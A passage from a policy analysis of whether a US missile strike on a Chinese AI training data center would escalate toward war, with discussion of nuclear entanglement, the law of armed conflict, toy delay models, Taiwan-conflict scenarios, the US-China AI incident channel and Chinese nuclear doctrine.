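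In 2021, Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa disputed the idea that weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles are especially destabilizing. Geist and colleagues themselves call escalation through technological entanglement a "plausible yet remote possibility", partly because Chinese missile brigades other than those with the DF-26 show some signs of whether they are nuclear or conventional. They consider the geographic risk limited but credible. The China teams in the CSIS-MIT games also stayed calm when conventional attacks hit command posts with both roles.

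Chinese experts have mostly been skeptical too. Li Bin and Zhao Tong, two specialists on Chinese nuclear policy, showed that in the mid-2010s their colleagues tended to dismiss the risk as not credible, even though they understood it. Lu Yin, a Chinese senior colonel, wrote in a 2021 textbook that some American weapons blur the line between nuclear and conventional war and that entanglement could cause escalation in a crisis. Chinese authors seldom apply the same reasoning to their own forces.

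If Chinese officers don't expect conventional strikes to threaten their nuclear forces, they may correctly interpret a strike on a data center as no threat to those forces. But they may also have done little to prepare for a strike that does seem to threaten them, and could be more alarmed by one. The skeptics have the better case for a single strike on a facility with only civilian uses. Their case is weaker if the facility supports military command or the strike comes with attacks on radars and air defenses.

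### When a data center is a military objective

Chinese leaders would also ask what the facility had been doing. The answer also matters under the law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight once a war has begun. That law classifies everything an attacker might hit as either a military objective or a civilian object. An airfield used by bombers attacking Taiwan is clearly a military objective. Data centers are harder to classify, and lawyers have given them more attention since Iran attacked Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, as *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

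Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the accepted test for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For a data center, the relevant considerations are its current use and its "purpose", meaning its future use.

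A facility that processes intelligence or runs the software an army uses to choose targets would easily pass the first part of the test. A contract between its owner and the military isn't enough, because the building itself has to do military work. It also isn't enough that engineers once trained a military AI system there, because destroying the facility gives the attacker no military advantage unless it still serves the military or will do so. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on what the specific facility is doing "at the specific moment".

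This test is hard to apply to an unfinished AI model. Suppose American intelligence believes that a training run in China will produce a system able to disable US nuclear forces. Supporters of a strike could argue that the facility has a military purpose even though nobody has used the model yet. The US Defense Department's legal manual, which Just Security quotes, partly supports them because it says that the advantage "need not be immediate". But it also says that the advantage can't be hypothetical or speculative, and commanders must presume that an object is protected unless their information indicates otherwise. Just Security says that if the Gulf facilities had no current military use, their future military use would have to be almost certain. Few forecasts about superintelligence are that firm. MAIM's reason for attacking a project, that it might one day give China dominance, is therefore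 a weak basis for calling the building a military objective now.

Mixed civilian and military use makes the problem worse, and it is probably common, since the same chips can serve a bank and an army on the same day. Lawyers often call such places dual-use, but the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) points out that the law of armed conflict doesn't recognize the concept. There is no middle category between civilian objects and military objectives, according to *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), also from the institute. An object that meets the test for a military objective is one, even if most of its use is civilian.

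The strike must still be proportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Just Security describes two views of how to count the civilian parts of a data center. The United States and Israel treat a building that can't be attacked in part as wholly military, so they don't count the loss of civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross and many others think that loss counts. On either view, the attacker must count injuries to people in and near the building and damage to other civilian property.

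Suppose that a tenth of a Chinese data center's computing serves the navy and the rest serves hospitals, shops and private software companies. Under the American view, the navy's share could make the whole building a lawful target. Under the Red Cross view, planners would also have to weigh the destruction of the other nine-tenths and look for a less destructive method, such as a cyberattack on the navy's part. If the building were struck, Beijing would see hospitals and shops lose service whichever view American lawyers took.

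American practice gives Beijing some reason to expect a broad interpretation of what counts as a military target. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin trace how the United States has expanded its attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses, from Iraqi power systems and bridges in 1991 to a wide range of sites in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. A data center's power plant is legally a separate object, and if it also supplies a town, the attacker must weigh the effects on the town's people.

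These rules apply only to the conduct of a war. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether a state may use force at all, and under it a peacetime strike would have to qualify as self-defense. According to Just Security, Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain began an international armed conflict with each of them. By the same reasoning, an American missile that hit a Chinese data center in peacetime would begin one between the United States and China, however narrow its purpose.

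Beijing might not respond with restraint even if Washington had a sound legal argument for the strike. *Clouds of war*, published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), accepts that a data center with both civilian and military uses may be a legitimate target, but warns that striking one risks widening a conflict. The evidence Washington would need for its legal case would also make the strike look more like an attack on China's military command.

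### How long one strike would delay a project

Ports and airfields can be worth attacking even if the damage lasts only a week. In an invasion that succeeds or fails within about a month, a week without a port can leave troops short of ammunition. An AI project runs on a longer schedule, so the attacker has to interrupt it for much longer, which could be difficult.

Imagine that a training run needs 100 days on five equal sites, or 500 site-days of work. If an attack destroys some sites at the start and the developer can redistribute the work among the rest, the run takes

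$$T = \frac{500}{5-k}$$

days, where *k* is the number of sites destroyed.

| Sites destroyed | Length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | None |
| 1 | 125 days | 25 days |
| 2 | 167 days | 67 days |
| 3 | 250 days | 150 days |
| 4 | 500 days | 400 days |

Losing one site delays the developer by less than a month. Delaney's estimates for IAPS cover attacks that delay AI development by at least six months. To delay this run that long, the attacker would have to destroy four of the five sites.

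Most people would call an attack on four large facilities in different parts of China a campaign. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an escalation ladder whose fifth rung is a large-scale attack on many data centers. An attacker who began on the fourth rung and wanted a long delay would probably have to move to the fifth.

The numbers are invented. They assume that the sites are equal and can train a model together without losing speed, and that the attack comes on the first day, destroys whole sites and leaves the others untouched. They also assume that the developer has no spare computers and can't repair anything. In practice, training across distant sites may be slower, and losing one could disrupt the others for a while, which would make a single strike more effective than the table shows. But if China could replace the project's losses by moving over as many chips as it lost from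 commercial work, one strike might cause almost no delay, and the attacker would have to consider bombing data centers that ran only consumer services.

The delay also depends on whether a copy of the model survives. Developers save the model's weights during training, so if a current copy exists somewhere else, an attack destroys computing capacity but not past progress. Suppose the attack comes on day 80 and destroys four sites. The remaining 100 site-days of work take 100 days on the last site, so the run finishes on day 180. The delay is 80 days, compared with 400 for the same attack on the first day. If the attack destroys just one site but also every copy of the weights, the developer has to start again with four sites and finishes on day 205. Storing a copy elsewhere is cheap, and it can reduce the delay more than saving three data centers would.

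A cautious government would want to wait for good evidence that a project was dangerous, and the evidence would tend to improve as the training run went on. Waiting makes a mistaken attack less likely but also reduces the delay an attack can cause, which is a problem for MAIM. Once the model is finished and copies exist elsewhere, bombing the training site can't eliminate the model, but it could still reduce the number of chips available to run it.

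Repair shortens the delay further. If the developer can restore all the destroyed capacity after 60 days, losing one site on the first day delays the run by only 12 days, and losing four delays it by 48. To delay the run longer, an attacker would have to strike the repaired sites again. Repair might take much longer than 60 days if China couldn't replace the chips, and some of the damage could be permanent. In that case, the table gives a better estimate than this calculation.

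A single strike would be most effective if all the computers were in one place, because destroying that site would stop the training run completely. If copies of the weights were safe and repairs took 60 days, the delay would be 60 days, but without repairs or other computers the project would end. Even with several sites, if one does 80 percent of the work, losing it at the start of the run has the same effect as losing four of five equal sites. A developer who fears an attack therefore has a reason to spread the work evenly.

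A strike is also harder to justify legally when the work is spread across several sites. Just Security notes that if a military keeps its data in several data centers, destroying one gives the attacker only a limited advantage to weigh against the harm to civilians. The same reasoning should apply to AI training. The smallest strike might be the easiest to present as limited, but civilian harm would be harder to justify because the strike would have little effect.

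The speed of a campaign can also raise the risk of escalation. In a simple model from Geist and colleagues, China escalates once the United States has hit a certain number of targets. A fast campaign reaches that number sooner and gives Chinese leaders less time to think. A campaign that starts slowly and then accelerates may be especially dangerous, because Chinese leaders have to guess how far it will go at the new pace. Geist and colleagues see advantages in a slower campaign, which gives both sides more chances to stop.

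A slow campaign against an AI project would give the developer time to copy the weights, find other computers and move the work, so an attacker whose main aim was delay would try to hit every important site at once. Missiles might then fly toward several parts of China's interior, perhaps including regions with nuclear silos. The small size of an attack is the best clue that it is limited, and Chinese officers would lose that clue. Even if the United States hit only one site, Beijing would have to consider whether the others were next, because it could also work out that hitting one was unlikely to be enough.

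## How the stage of a Taiwan conflict changes what the strike means

Whether Beijing expected more missiles would depend heavily on what was already happening around Taiwan. The same strike could be the first attack of a war or one of hundreds that day.

In a hypothetical strike, American aircraft over the sea fire conventional missiles at one data center in northern China, several hundred kilometers inland. The missiles destroy the data halls and kill some of the night staff. As far as anyone outside China knows, the facility trains a leading AI model and does no military work. The US government says the project was becoming too dangerous.

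The table keeps this strike the same and changes only the state of the conflict. The comparison is inference, because neither the wargames nor the papers on MAIM cover such a strike over the course of a Taiwan conflict.

| Situation | Threshold the strike crosses | What Beijing could reasonably infer | What Washington gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | From peace to war | The US will use force to keep China behind in AI | Peace, and the ability to say that China fired first |
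| Taiwan crisis without fighting | From crisis to war | The war over Taiwan has begun | The chance of a settlement before anyone fights |
| Blockade with fighting only at sea | End of the mainland sanctuary | The shoreline no longer limits the war | The main limit both sides were observing |
| Invasion in which the US has spared the mainland | End of the mainland sanctuary | The invasion ports are next | The same limit, with no help to Taiwan in return |
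| Invasion in which the US is already hitting ports and airfields | From the invasion force to China's long-term power | Calling off the invasion would not end the attacks | The restriction to targets that serve the invasion |

### Peacetime and crisis

Beijing would find the strike's purpose easiest to understand in peacetime, when there would be no other fighting it could be part of. If Washington had climbed the MAIM escalation ladder, it would already have issued warnings and launched open cyberattacks. Chinese forces would probably not be on high alert, so their leaders would have more time to work out what had happened.

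China would still see the strike as an unprovoked bombing, and it would follow a series of American restrictions on AI hardware. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the tests facing US-China relations. The US Commerce Department has also restricted access to advanced processors through data centers abroad, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chinese leaders could easily see the strike as a more violent version of the same policy, which would make it harder for them to believe that Washington only wanted to stop one dangerous project.

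Washington would also lose a political advantage. In most Taiwan scenarios China attacks first, which helps a US president secure the use of bases in Japan and support at home. If China blockaded Taiwan a month after the strike, it could present the blockade as retaliation.

A crisis is probably a worse time to strike than peacetime. In a crisis, the Chinese coast guard might be boarding merchant ships bound for Taiwan before anyone has fired. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explains that a quarantine is not an act of war, while a blockade is. He warns that China could exploit the difference by describing its actions as an internal matter of sovereignty. If the United States then fired a missile at the mainland, it would be responding to a quarantine with an act of war.

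Chinese leaders could also reasonably conclude that the war had started, which would be a more obvious explanation for the strike than AI. Attackers often begin a war by hitting command and communications, and a large data center could be part of either. Beijing would know that American aircraft in Japan are easiest to destroy before they disperse, so a quick attack on their bases could make military sense.

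The strike could also remove the chance of settling the crisis through diplomacy. CSIS ran five blockade games in which teams could choose how far to escalate, and some found a way to limit the violence.

In both situations the United States would have started a war, even if it called the attack a single act of self-defense. China would then decide how to respond. It could respond mildly and let the fighting stop there, but a president couldn't count on that when ordering the missile strike.

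### A war that has spared the mainland

In one of CSIS's blockade games, China attacked ships offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys to the island. CSIS described both sides as "fighting with one arm tied behind their backs", but they still lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships over 20 weeks, and the United States and Taiwan lost more than a hundred merchant ships. The game shows how violent a war could become without anyone attacking the mainland. But the organizers had fixed the level of escalation, and real governments might not stay within it after such losses.

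Buchanan and colleagues call the first phase of a war, in which the limits on the fighting stay the same, an "agreed battle". In the next phase, those limits change. A strike on a data center could push a blockade from the first phase into the second, because Chinese leaders would see that the old limit no longer held but couldn't tell where the new one was. If the Americans had hit a missile battery that was sinking convoys, Chinese leaders might guess that they would attack other anti-ship weapons. After a strike on a data center, they would have no similar way to guess what the Americans would attack next.

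A president could be most tempted to strike during a blockade, however, because blockades are slow. A 100-day training run could start and finish within the 20 weeks of the CSIS game. The president might then face a frightening AI project and a naval war at the same time, which is less likely in a short invasion.

During an invasion, a strike on a data center would look strange if Washington had so far spared the mainland. American commanders would have left harbors full of troop ships alone to keep the war limited, even though American and Taiwanese people died as a result, and then bombed a building that has no effect on the landing. Chinese officers would probably expect attacks on the ports within hours, since a government that no longer cared about keeping the mainland off limits would have little reason to spare the best targets there.

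This is the worst trade-off of the five, because Washington would take on most of the danger of ending the mainland's sanctuary without helping Taiwan. A president willing to accept that danger could do more for the island's defense by firing the same missiles at a port. The strike makes sense only if the president considers the AI project more urgent than the invasion, and Beijing would then be right to think that the United States had a second war aim.

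After the strike, China might also abandon the restraint toward Guam and Japan that some China teams showed in the CSIS-MIT games. Chinese leaders already facing defeat on Taiwan would learn that they might lose their AI industry as well.

### A war that already includes the mainland

Once American missiles are hitting Chinese ports and airfields, a strike on a data center no longer crosses the threshold of attacking the mainland. It still departs from how the United States has been fighting. Every earlier target on the mainland has helped China carry out the invasion, so Beijing can infer that the United States is limiting itself to such targets, even though the mainland is no longer off limits.

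The data center strike mainly widens the aims of the war. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to weaken their country for decades to come, and then wonder whether shipyards, chip factories and the power grid would be attacked next. They would also have less reason to call off the invasion.

This interpretation could be less likely if China's military is using the data center to direct the invasion, because the site would then resemble the command posts that US forces are already attacking. It could also be less likely if Beijing doesn't notice anything special about the strike. A commander who sees reports of 200 explosions in one night may not ask why one was at a computing site, at least until someone tells him what the computers were for.

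A strike whose AI purpose went unnoticed would be less provocative but would do little to deter reckless AI projects. Other governments can't learn that such projects invite attack if they think the building was just another target in a war over Taiwan.

### Whether war makes the strike cheaper

This last situation gives supporters of AI strikes a serious argument. Much of the danger in bombing a data center in peacetime is that it would start a war, and that danger no longer applies once a war is under way. Delaney made a similar point about attacks on American AI infrastructure.

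The relevant cost is what the strike adds to the damage that the president already expects. Let *w* be the probability that it starts or widens a conventional war, and *C* the additional damage that would cause. Let Δ*q* be the increase in the probability of nuclear war, and *D* the damage from one. Then

$$\text{added cost} = wC + \Delta q\,D.$$

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a nuclear war would cause 100 units of damage and a conventional war over Taiwan would cause 20. A peacetime strike that has a 50 percent chance of starting the conventional war, and raises the risk of nuclear war from zero to 3 percent, adds 10 + 3 = 13 units of expected damage.

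In an invasion with mainland strikes, the conventional war is already happening, so suppose that the first term is zero. If the strike raises the nuclear risk from 10 to 15 percent, it adds 5 to the expected harm. The strike adds less harm than it would in peacetime, even though it increases the nuclear risk by more, and this would remain true unless the increase reached 13 percentage points.

The same reasoning supports a strike much less during a blockade, because a conventional war can still get considerably worse. With a 50 percent chance of additional harm of 12, and the same 5-point rise in nuclear risk, the added expected harm is 11. That is almost as much as in peacetime, so it matters a great deal whether "war" means fighting at sea or a general war that has already reached the mainland.

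Even in a general war, the calculation leaves out the damage a strike could do by making peace harder to reach. If the conventional war does its 20 units of damage over ten weeks, each extra week adds 2. A strike that convinced Beijing to fight for four more weeks would add 8 to the 5 above and eliminate the saving. Nobody knows how much longer China would fight, but an extra war aim seems more likely to lengthen a war than to shorten it.

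The benefit of the strike could also rise or fall once the war reached the mainland, and an American planner would need good intelligence about the project to know which. A developer who expected bombing would already have copied the model's weights and perhaps moved some of the work. The war itself could slow the project by diverting chips, electricity and engineers to the military. But a government that was losing might put more resources into an AI project it hoped would save it, and Washington would have few peaceful ways left to stop that.

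Striking a data center would also use up missiles that US forces could otherwise fire at ports and airfields, which could matter if the outcome on Taiwan is close.

If American planners assume that striking AI facilities adds little risk of escalation once a war has spread, Chinese leaders can assume the same about striking American data centers. If both governments expect a general war to include such attacks, each has a reason to act early to protect its own project or damage the other's. That expectation could make the war more likely to spread.

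So war makes the strike less escalatory in the fifth situation, at least if Beijing treats it as part of the existing bombing campaign. The argument is weak in the third situation and fails in the fourth, where the strike would end the mainland's status as a sanctuary.

### An exemption for AI facilities

If strikes on AI facilities are most dangerous when Beijing confuses them with the fight for Taiwan, Washington could try to separate the two in advance. For example, it could announce that US forces would not attack AI facilities in a Taiwan war, even if they attacked other targets on the mainland.

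This has some of the simplicity that Schelling wanted, because "no data centers" is a difference in kind, like his rule against gas. But nobody outside a data center can see whether it is doing military work, while soldiers can recognize gas when someone uses it. If the exemption covered every data center, the Chinese military would have a strong reason to move its computing into one. If the exemption left out data centers with military uses, American intelligence officers would decide which sites lost protection, and Beijing might reasonably suspect them of finding a military use whenever they wanted one.

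The exemption would also have to address power plants. A promise to spare the chips means little if US forces bomb the plant that powers them, but that plant may also supply a port they want to shut down.

Beijing may not believe the promise. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). An exemption would at least limit American missiles as well as Chinese ones. It might also suit a country that thinks it is ahead in AI. President Trump said in September that he didn't want to share AI advances because the United States was far ahead, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*, which relays a report by the Russian broadcaster RT. A leader in AI has more data centers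 to lose, which gives it a selfish reason to keep such a rule, but the United States would lose that reason if China caught up.

The promise to spare data centers would be most believable during a war in which the United States was already bombing the mainland. Each day that it struck ports but left data centers alone would give Beijing some evidence that it was keeping its word. In peacetime Beijing has no such evidence, because the United States is striking neither.

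An exemption limited to a Taiwan war would still allow strikes for other reasons, and Washington could preserve the MAIM threat by saying it would attack only a project that threatened everyone. This distinction would be hard to maintain in practice. If the United States struck a data center during a Taiwan war and said the project was the reason, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had acted under a real exception or broken its promise.

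### Presidential approval for each class of target

A second option is for the president to authorize strikes on the mainland separately for each class of target, with AI facilities as their own class. Commanders then couldn't add a data center to a list of "infrastructure" targets without the president having to consider the reason for striking it.

This works even if Beijing doesn't believe it, because it mainly affects the American side. It would prevent some strikes that no president wanted, and it would force the White House to consider whether striking a data center justified a new war aim. That makes it the most useful of the three proposals, though it does the least to reassure China.

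Chinese leaders can't see the approval process. If Washington publicized it, they would know that the president had deliberately chosen any strike on a data center, and it would be harder for either side to pass the attack off as a mistake. That excuse is sometimes useful to a government that wants to keep an attack small.

If the strike also required attacks on air defenses, the president would need to approve both, and Beijing would see explosions at radar sites before any sign that the target was an AI project.

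### A message about the purpose of the strike

Washington could also tell Beijing directly that the strike concerns AI and not Taiwan. But an American government planning a much larger attack would want to send the same message.

Suppose Chinese leaders initially see a 60 percent chance that the strike is the start of a wider attack. They think Washington would be 95 percent likely to send a reassuring message if the strike were limited, and 80 percent likely if it were not. Hearing the message should lower their estimate only to about 56 percent.

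Chinese leaders would learn more from an action that a government planning a wider attack would be unlikely to take. For example, Washington might pull its aircraft carriers and bombers away from China before the strike. If Chinese leaders thought a government planning only a limited strike would do this 90 percent of the time, and one planning a wider attack 10 percent of the time, their estimate of the chance of a wider attack would fall from 60 to 14 percent. These numbers are invented too, but the difference between words and actions like this one doesn't depend on the exact values.

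Pulling forces back is the most persuasive reassurance, but it is plausible mainly in peacetime. In a crisis it would leave Taiwan exposed, and in an invasion it could mean giving up the island's defense.

A warning to Beijing would also be hard to time. A day's notice would let the developer copy the weights and evacuate some staff, and it would alert air defenses. A message after the explosions would come too late to calm officers who had already seen the missiles. A warning timed to avoid both problems might leave Washington only minutes to reach someone in Beijing with the authority to hold Chinese forces back.

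China would also weigh the message against everything else the United States was doing. According to Buchanan and colleagues, American players in earlier Livermore wargames tended to send conflicting signals and ignore the opponent's political goals. They used important terms such as "proportionality" in different ways, and wartime leaders were reluctant to start the dialogue that de-escalation required. A president who said the attack was not about Taiwan while moving more ships toward the island would also be sending conflicting signals.

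The 2026 Livermore game gives another reason for doubt. Its organizers concluded that national leaders could not manage crises in Europe, Korea and Taiwan separately. When the United States answered Russian nuclear use in Europe with only conventional weapons, its opponents in Asia took greater risks. If events on different continents affected one another that much, it seems optimistic to expect two disputes with the same country to be handled separately, especially while American missiles are landing on that country's territory.

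Messages have some value. According to the Chinese account in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026), President Trump told Xi Jinping at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Beijing evidently wants such assurances and publicizes them. Repeating this one after a peacetime strike might help Chinese leaders who were already looking for a reason not to attack Taiwan, but it is unlikely to persuade those who thought the war had begun.

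### The AI incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel for AI emergencies, but it doesn't appear to cover attacks on data centers. The idea goes back to high-level talks in California in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and shifted the discussion to export controls, according to attendees who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The channel returned to the agenda in May 2026 because Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic with powerful hacking abilities, had alarmed both governments.

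*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20. The proposal left out chip export controls. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced agreement on the alert channel and a regular AI dialogue at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week.

The official texts are short. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com staff article, quotes the White House as promising a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The Chinese text refers to AI incidents instead. The White House said the next exchange would come by November, which Berkowitz (2026) also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid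 AI tensions*. The Chinese text says it will take place in November.

Neither the US nor China explained what counts as an incident or which agencies would use their planned AI incident channel, according to VietNamNet. Its account of the American proposal mentions cyberattacks, biological misuse, failures of autonomous systems and threats to critical infrastructure. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent that broke into computers in either country could trigger an alert, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

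These are all things an AI system might do, whereas in the hypothetical strike the AI facility is the target of a missile. American officials could still use the channel to explain the attack, but the people at the other end might be technical staff with no authority over Chinese forces. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. A missile heading inland would call for at least that level of attention, and probably a military line as well.

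Progress since September has been slow. On November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and include exchanges on how to test advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They scheduled the next round for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網, part of Taiwan's United Daily News group. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, led the first round, which again suggests that neither government designed the arrangement for a military emergency.

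Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. Even if both governments keep to the agreement, a human could still decide to bomb a data center.

The threat of strikes could make the incident channel less useful. Triolo told VOA that the channel could be useful in periods of tension if the two sides protected sensitive information. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a powerful AI system, an honest alert would let the United States prepare, but it would also confirm that the laboratory had a dangerous project, which is the evidence an American president would want before attacking it. Chinese officials would have good reason to delay an alert if they thought Washington might use it to choose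 a target.

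## How Chinese doctrine treats retaliation and what form it could take

If American missiles destroyed a Chinese data center, China's leaders would have to respond before they could be sure what Washington intended. Their published policy settles only part of that decision. China's 2019 defense white paper repeats a formula, dating back to Mao Zedong, that China will not attack unless it is attacked but will certainly counterattack if it is. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) commits the country to "striking only after being attacked" and to protecting its sovereignty, security and development interests.

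A missile strike on an AI project would fit the ordinary meaning of these words. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, lists economic development and territorial claims among the core interests that Beijing refuses to negotiate over. A bombing would also leave no doubt that someone had attacked China, while a secret cyberattack might.

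The formula doesn't say how soon China would counterattack, where or with what weapons.

### Active defense and war control

China calls its military strategy "active defense". The Department of Defense describes it as strategic defense combined with offensive action, and says it allows preemptive attacks at the level of battles and campaigns. A Chinese "counterattack" can therefore be a large offensive. In 1979, China invaded Vietnam at a time, place and scale of its own choosing, called the operation a counterattack in self-defense, and withdrew after about a month.

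More detail comes from textbooks, which have less authority than government policy. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy*. The Chinese military's Academy of Military Science published editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013, and its National Defense University has produced its own versions. These books show what senior military scholars teach officers. They don't bind China's leader, Xi Jinping, and the strategic guidelines that direct the armed forces are secret.

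The 2001 edition separates a political "first shot" from a military one. It holds that a country that violates China's sovereignty or territorial integrity has already fired the first shot politically, so China may open fire first. The argument was meant mainly for Taiwan. China wouldn't need this argument after a strike on a data center, because the United States would have fired first in both senses. Beijing would regard an attack on an American air base the next day as self-defense, even if the aircraft there had taken no part in the strike.

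Chinese military writers also discuss "war control", which the Department of Defense summarizes as using every kind of national power to control the timing, pace, scope and scale of escalation. If China can't avoid a war, its forces should seize the initiative, moderate escalation and limit the war's cost and length. These instructions can conflict. A Chinese general could cite war control to support a quick attack on American bases, which might seize the initiative, or a delayed and smaller response, which would do more to moderate escalation.

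The Pentagon thinks recent Chinese military writings show growing comfort with conventional escalation, including precision strikes on targets far outside the combat zone. It also thinks China would probably keep its political aims limited, even in a war that mobilized the whole country. This is an American reading of Chinese texts. The Chinese military hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and the officers who write confidently about controlling escalation have never had to do so against the United States.

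Deterrence in these writings goes well beyond nuclear weapons. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *Modernizing Deterrence* (2023) describes a "new strategic triad" of nuclear, cyber and space capabilities. Fiona Cunningham, a US-based political scientist, argues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that China developed cyber weapons, space weapons and precise conventional missiles partly as substitutes for nuclear threats. These weapons let Beijing pressure a stronger enemy without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If she is right, China acquired them for problems similar to a strike on a data center.

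### The promise not to use nuclear weapons first

China's 2025 white paper promises no first use of nuclear weapons "at any time and under any circumstances", and the government has used much the same language for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* observed that the nuclear passages of the 2019 white paper largely repeated those of 2015. *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes the doctrine as one of minimum deterrence for self-defense.

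The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the new white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in about 20 years, but says it gives little explanation for the large increase in China's nuclear forces. That increase makes China's unchanged nuclear promise harder to believe.

In November 2026, Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the statement wouldn't force anyone to comply. China and the other four recognized nuclear powers had already said much the same in January 2022.

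Major General Zhu Chenghu, a dean at the National Defense University, made the best-known Chinese statement to the contrary. In July 2005, he told foreign journalists that he thought China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired missiles and guided weapons at targets on Chinese territory. He counted Chinese warships and aircraft as territory. He said China was prepared to lose every city east of Xi'an and that the Americans should expect to lose hundreds of their own.

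Zhu and the Foreign Ministry both said he was giving his personal opinion, and the foreign minister repeated the no-first-use promise. Press reports later said the university had disciplined Zhu.

There is little reason to think Zhu was describing policy. If he had been, a strike on a data center would bring nuclear retaliation simply because it hit the mainland. In 2005, China had few conventional means of hurting the United States, which gave a Chinese general a reason to exaggerate the nuclear danger. China has many more conventional means now. The remark may still be useful to Beijing because American officials remember it and the Chinese government never had to endorse it.

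The 2004 *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, written for China's missile force, deserves more weight, although it too is a textbook. It discusses "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence" when a stronger enemy threatens conventional attacks on targets such as nuclear power stations, hydroelectric dams, and the capital or other major cities. It also gives the example of a conventional war going so badly that the country's survival is in danger.

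Scholars disagree about what "lowering the threshold" means. Cunningham and Fravel, in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), interpret the passage to mean that China would try to stop the attacks by signaling that it might use nuclear weapons, without having decided to use them. Others find this distinction less comforting, because if the threat failed, Chinese leaders would have to carry it out or back down.

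An American strike on an AI facility could fall under this passage without the planner intending it. Data centers aren't on the list, and destroying one would not flood a valley or spread radiation. But an AI facility includes its power supply, and southwestern China, which has two of the national computing hubs, gets much of its electricity from dams. A planner who attacked a dam to stop a training run, perhaps to avoid killing people in the data halls, would be hitting a target specifically mentioned in the Chinese text.

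### Whether the promise would survive a war

Cunningham and Fravel think China is unlikely to use nuclear weapons first. They studied Chinese writings and interviewed Chinese experts for *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), and many of the experts doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, which is a reason never to start one. The same experts were fairly confident that a conventional war would not become nuclear. The title refers to the danger that such confidence may make leaders too willing to escalate a conventional war.

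Caitlin Talmadge worries that a war would put pressure on China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), she argues that a large American conventional campaign could threaten China's nuclear forces, or appear to, while also convincing Beijing that American aims had grown. Chinese leaders might then use nuclear weapons while they still could. Her argument depends on what US forces attack and how the campaign develops, so it does not imply that every explosion on the mainland would have this effect.

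In 2005, Shen Dingli, a Chinese scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, considered a case in which China's conventional forces had been devastated and Taiwan was taking the opportunity to declare independence. He found it inconceivable that China would then let conventional weapons destroy its nuclear arsenal rather than use it.

The Pentagon is also skeptical of the promise. Its 2024 report said China would probably consider a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command, or that had effects comparable to a nuclear strike. The report said the same of a defeat over Taiwan that gravely endangered Communist Party rule. The 2025 edition doesn't repeat this, but the omission is poor evidence that the Pentagon changed its mind. The new format concentrates on recent information, as *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*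 (Korda, 2026) explains.

The 2025 report says that Beijing probably wants its nuclear weapons to discourage American involvement in a conventional war, while it continues to reaffirm its policy of no first use. The two positions are compatible if China only wants Washington to worry about nuclear use, but they become harder to reconcile once the United States has intervened anyway.

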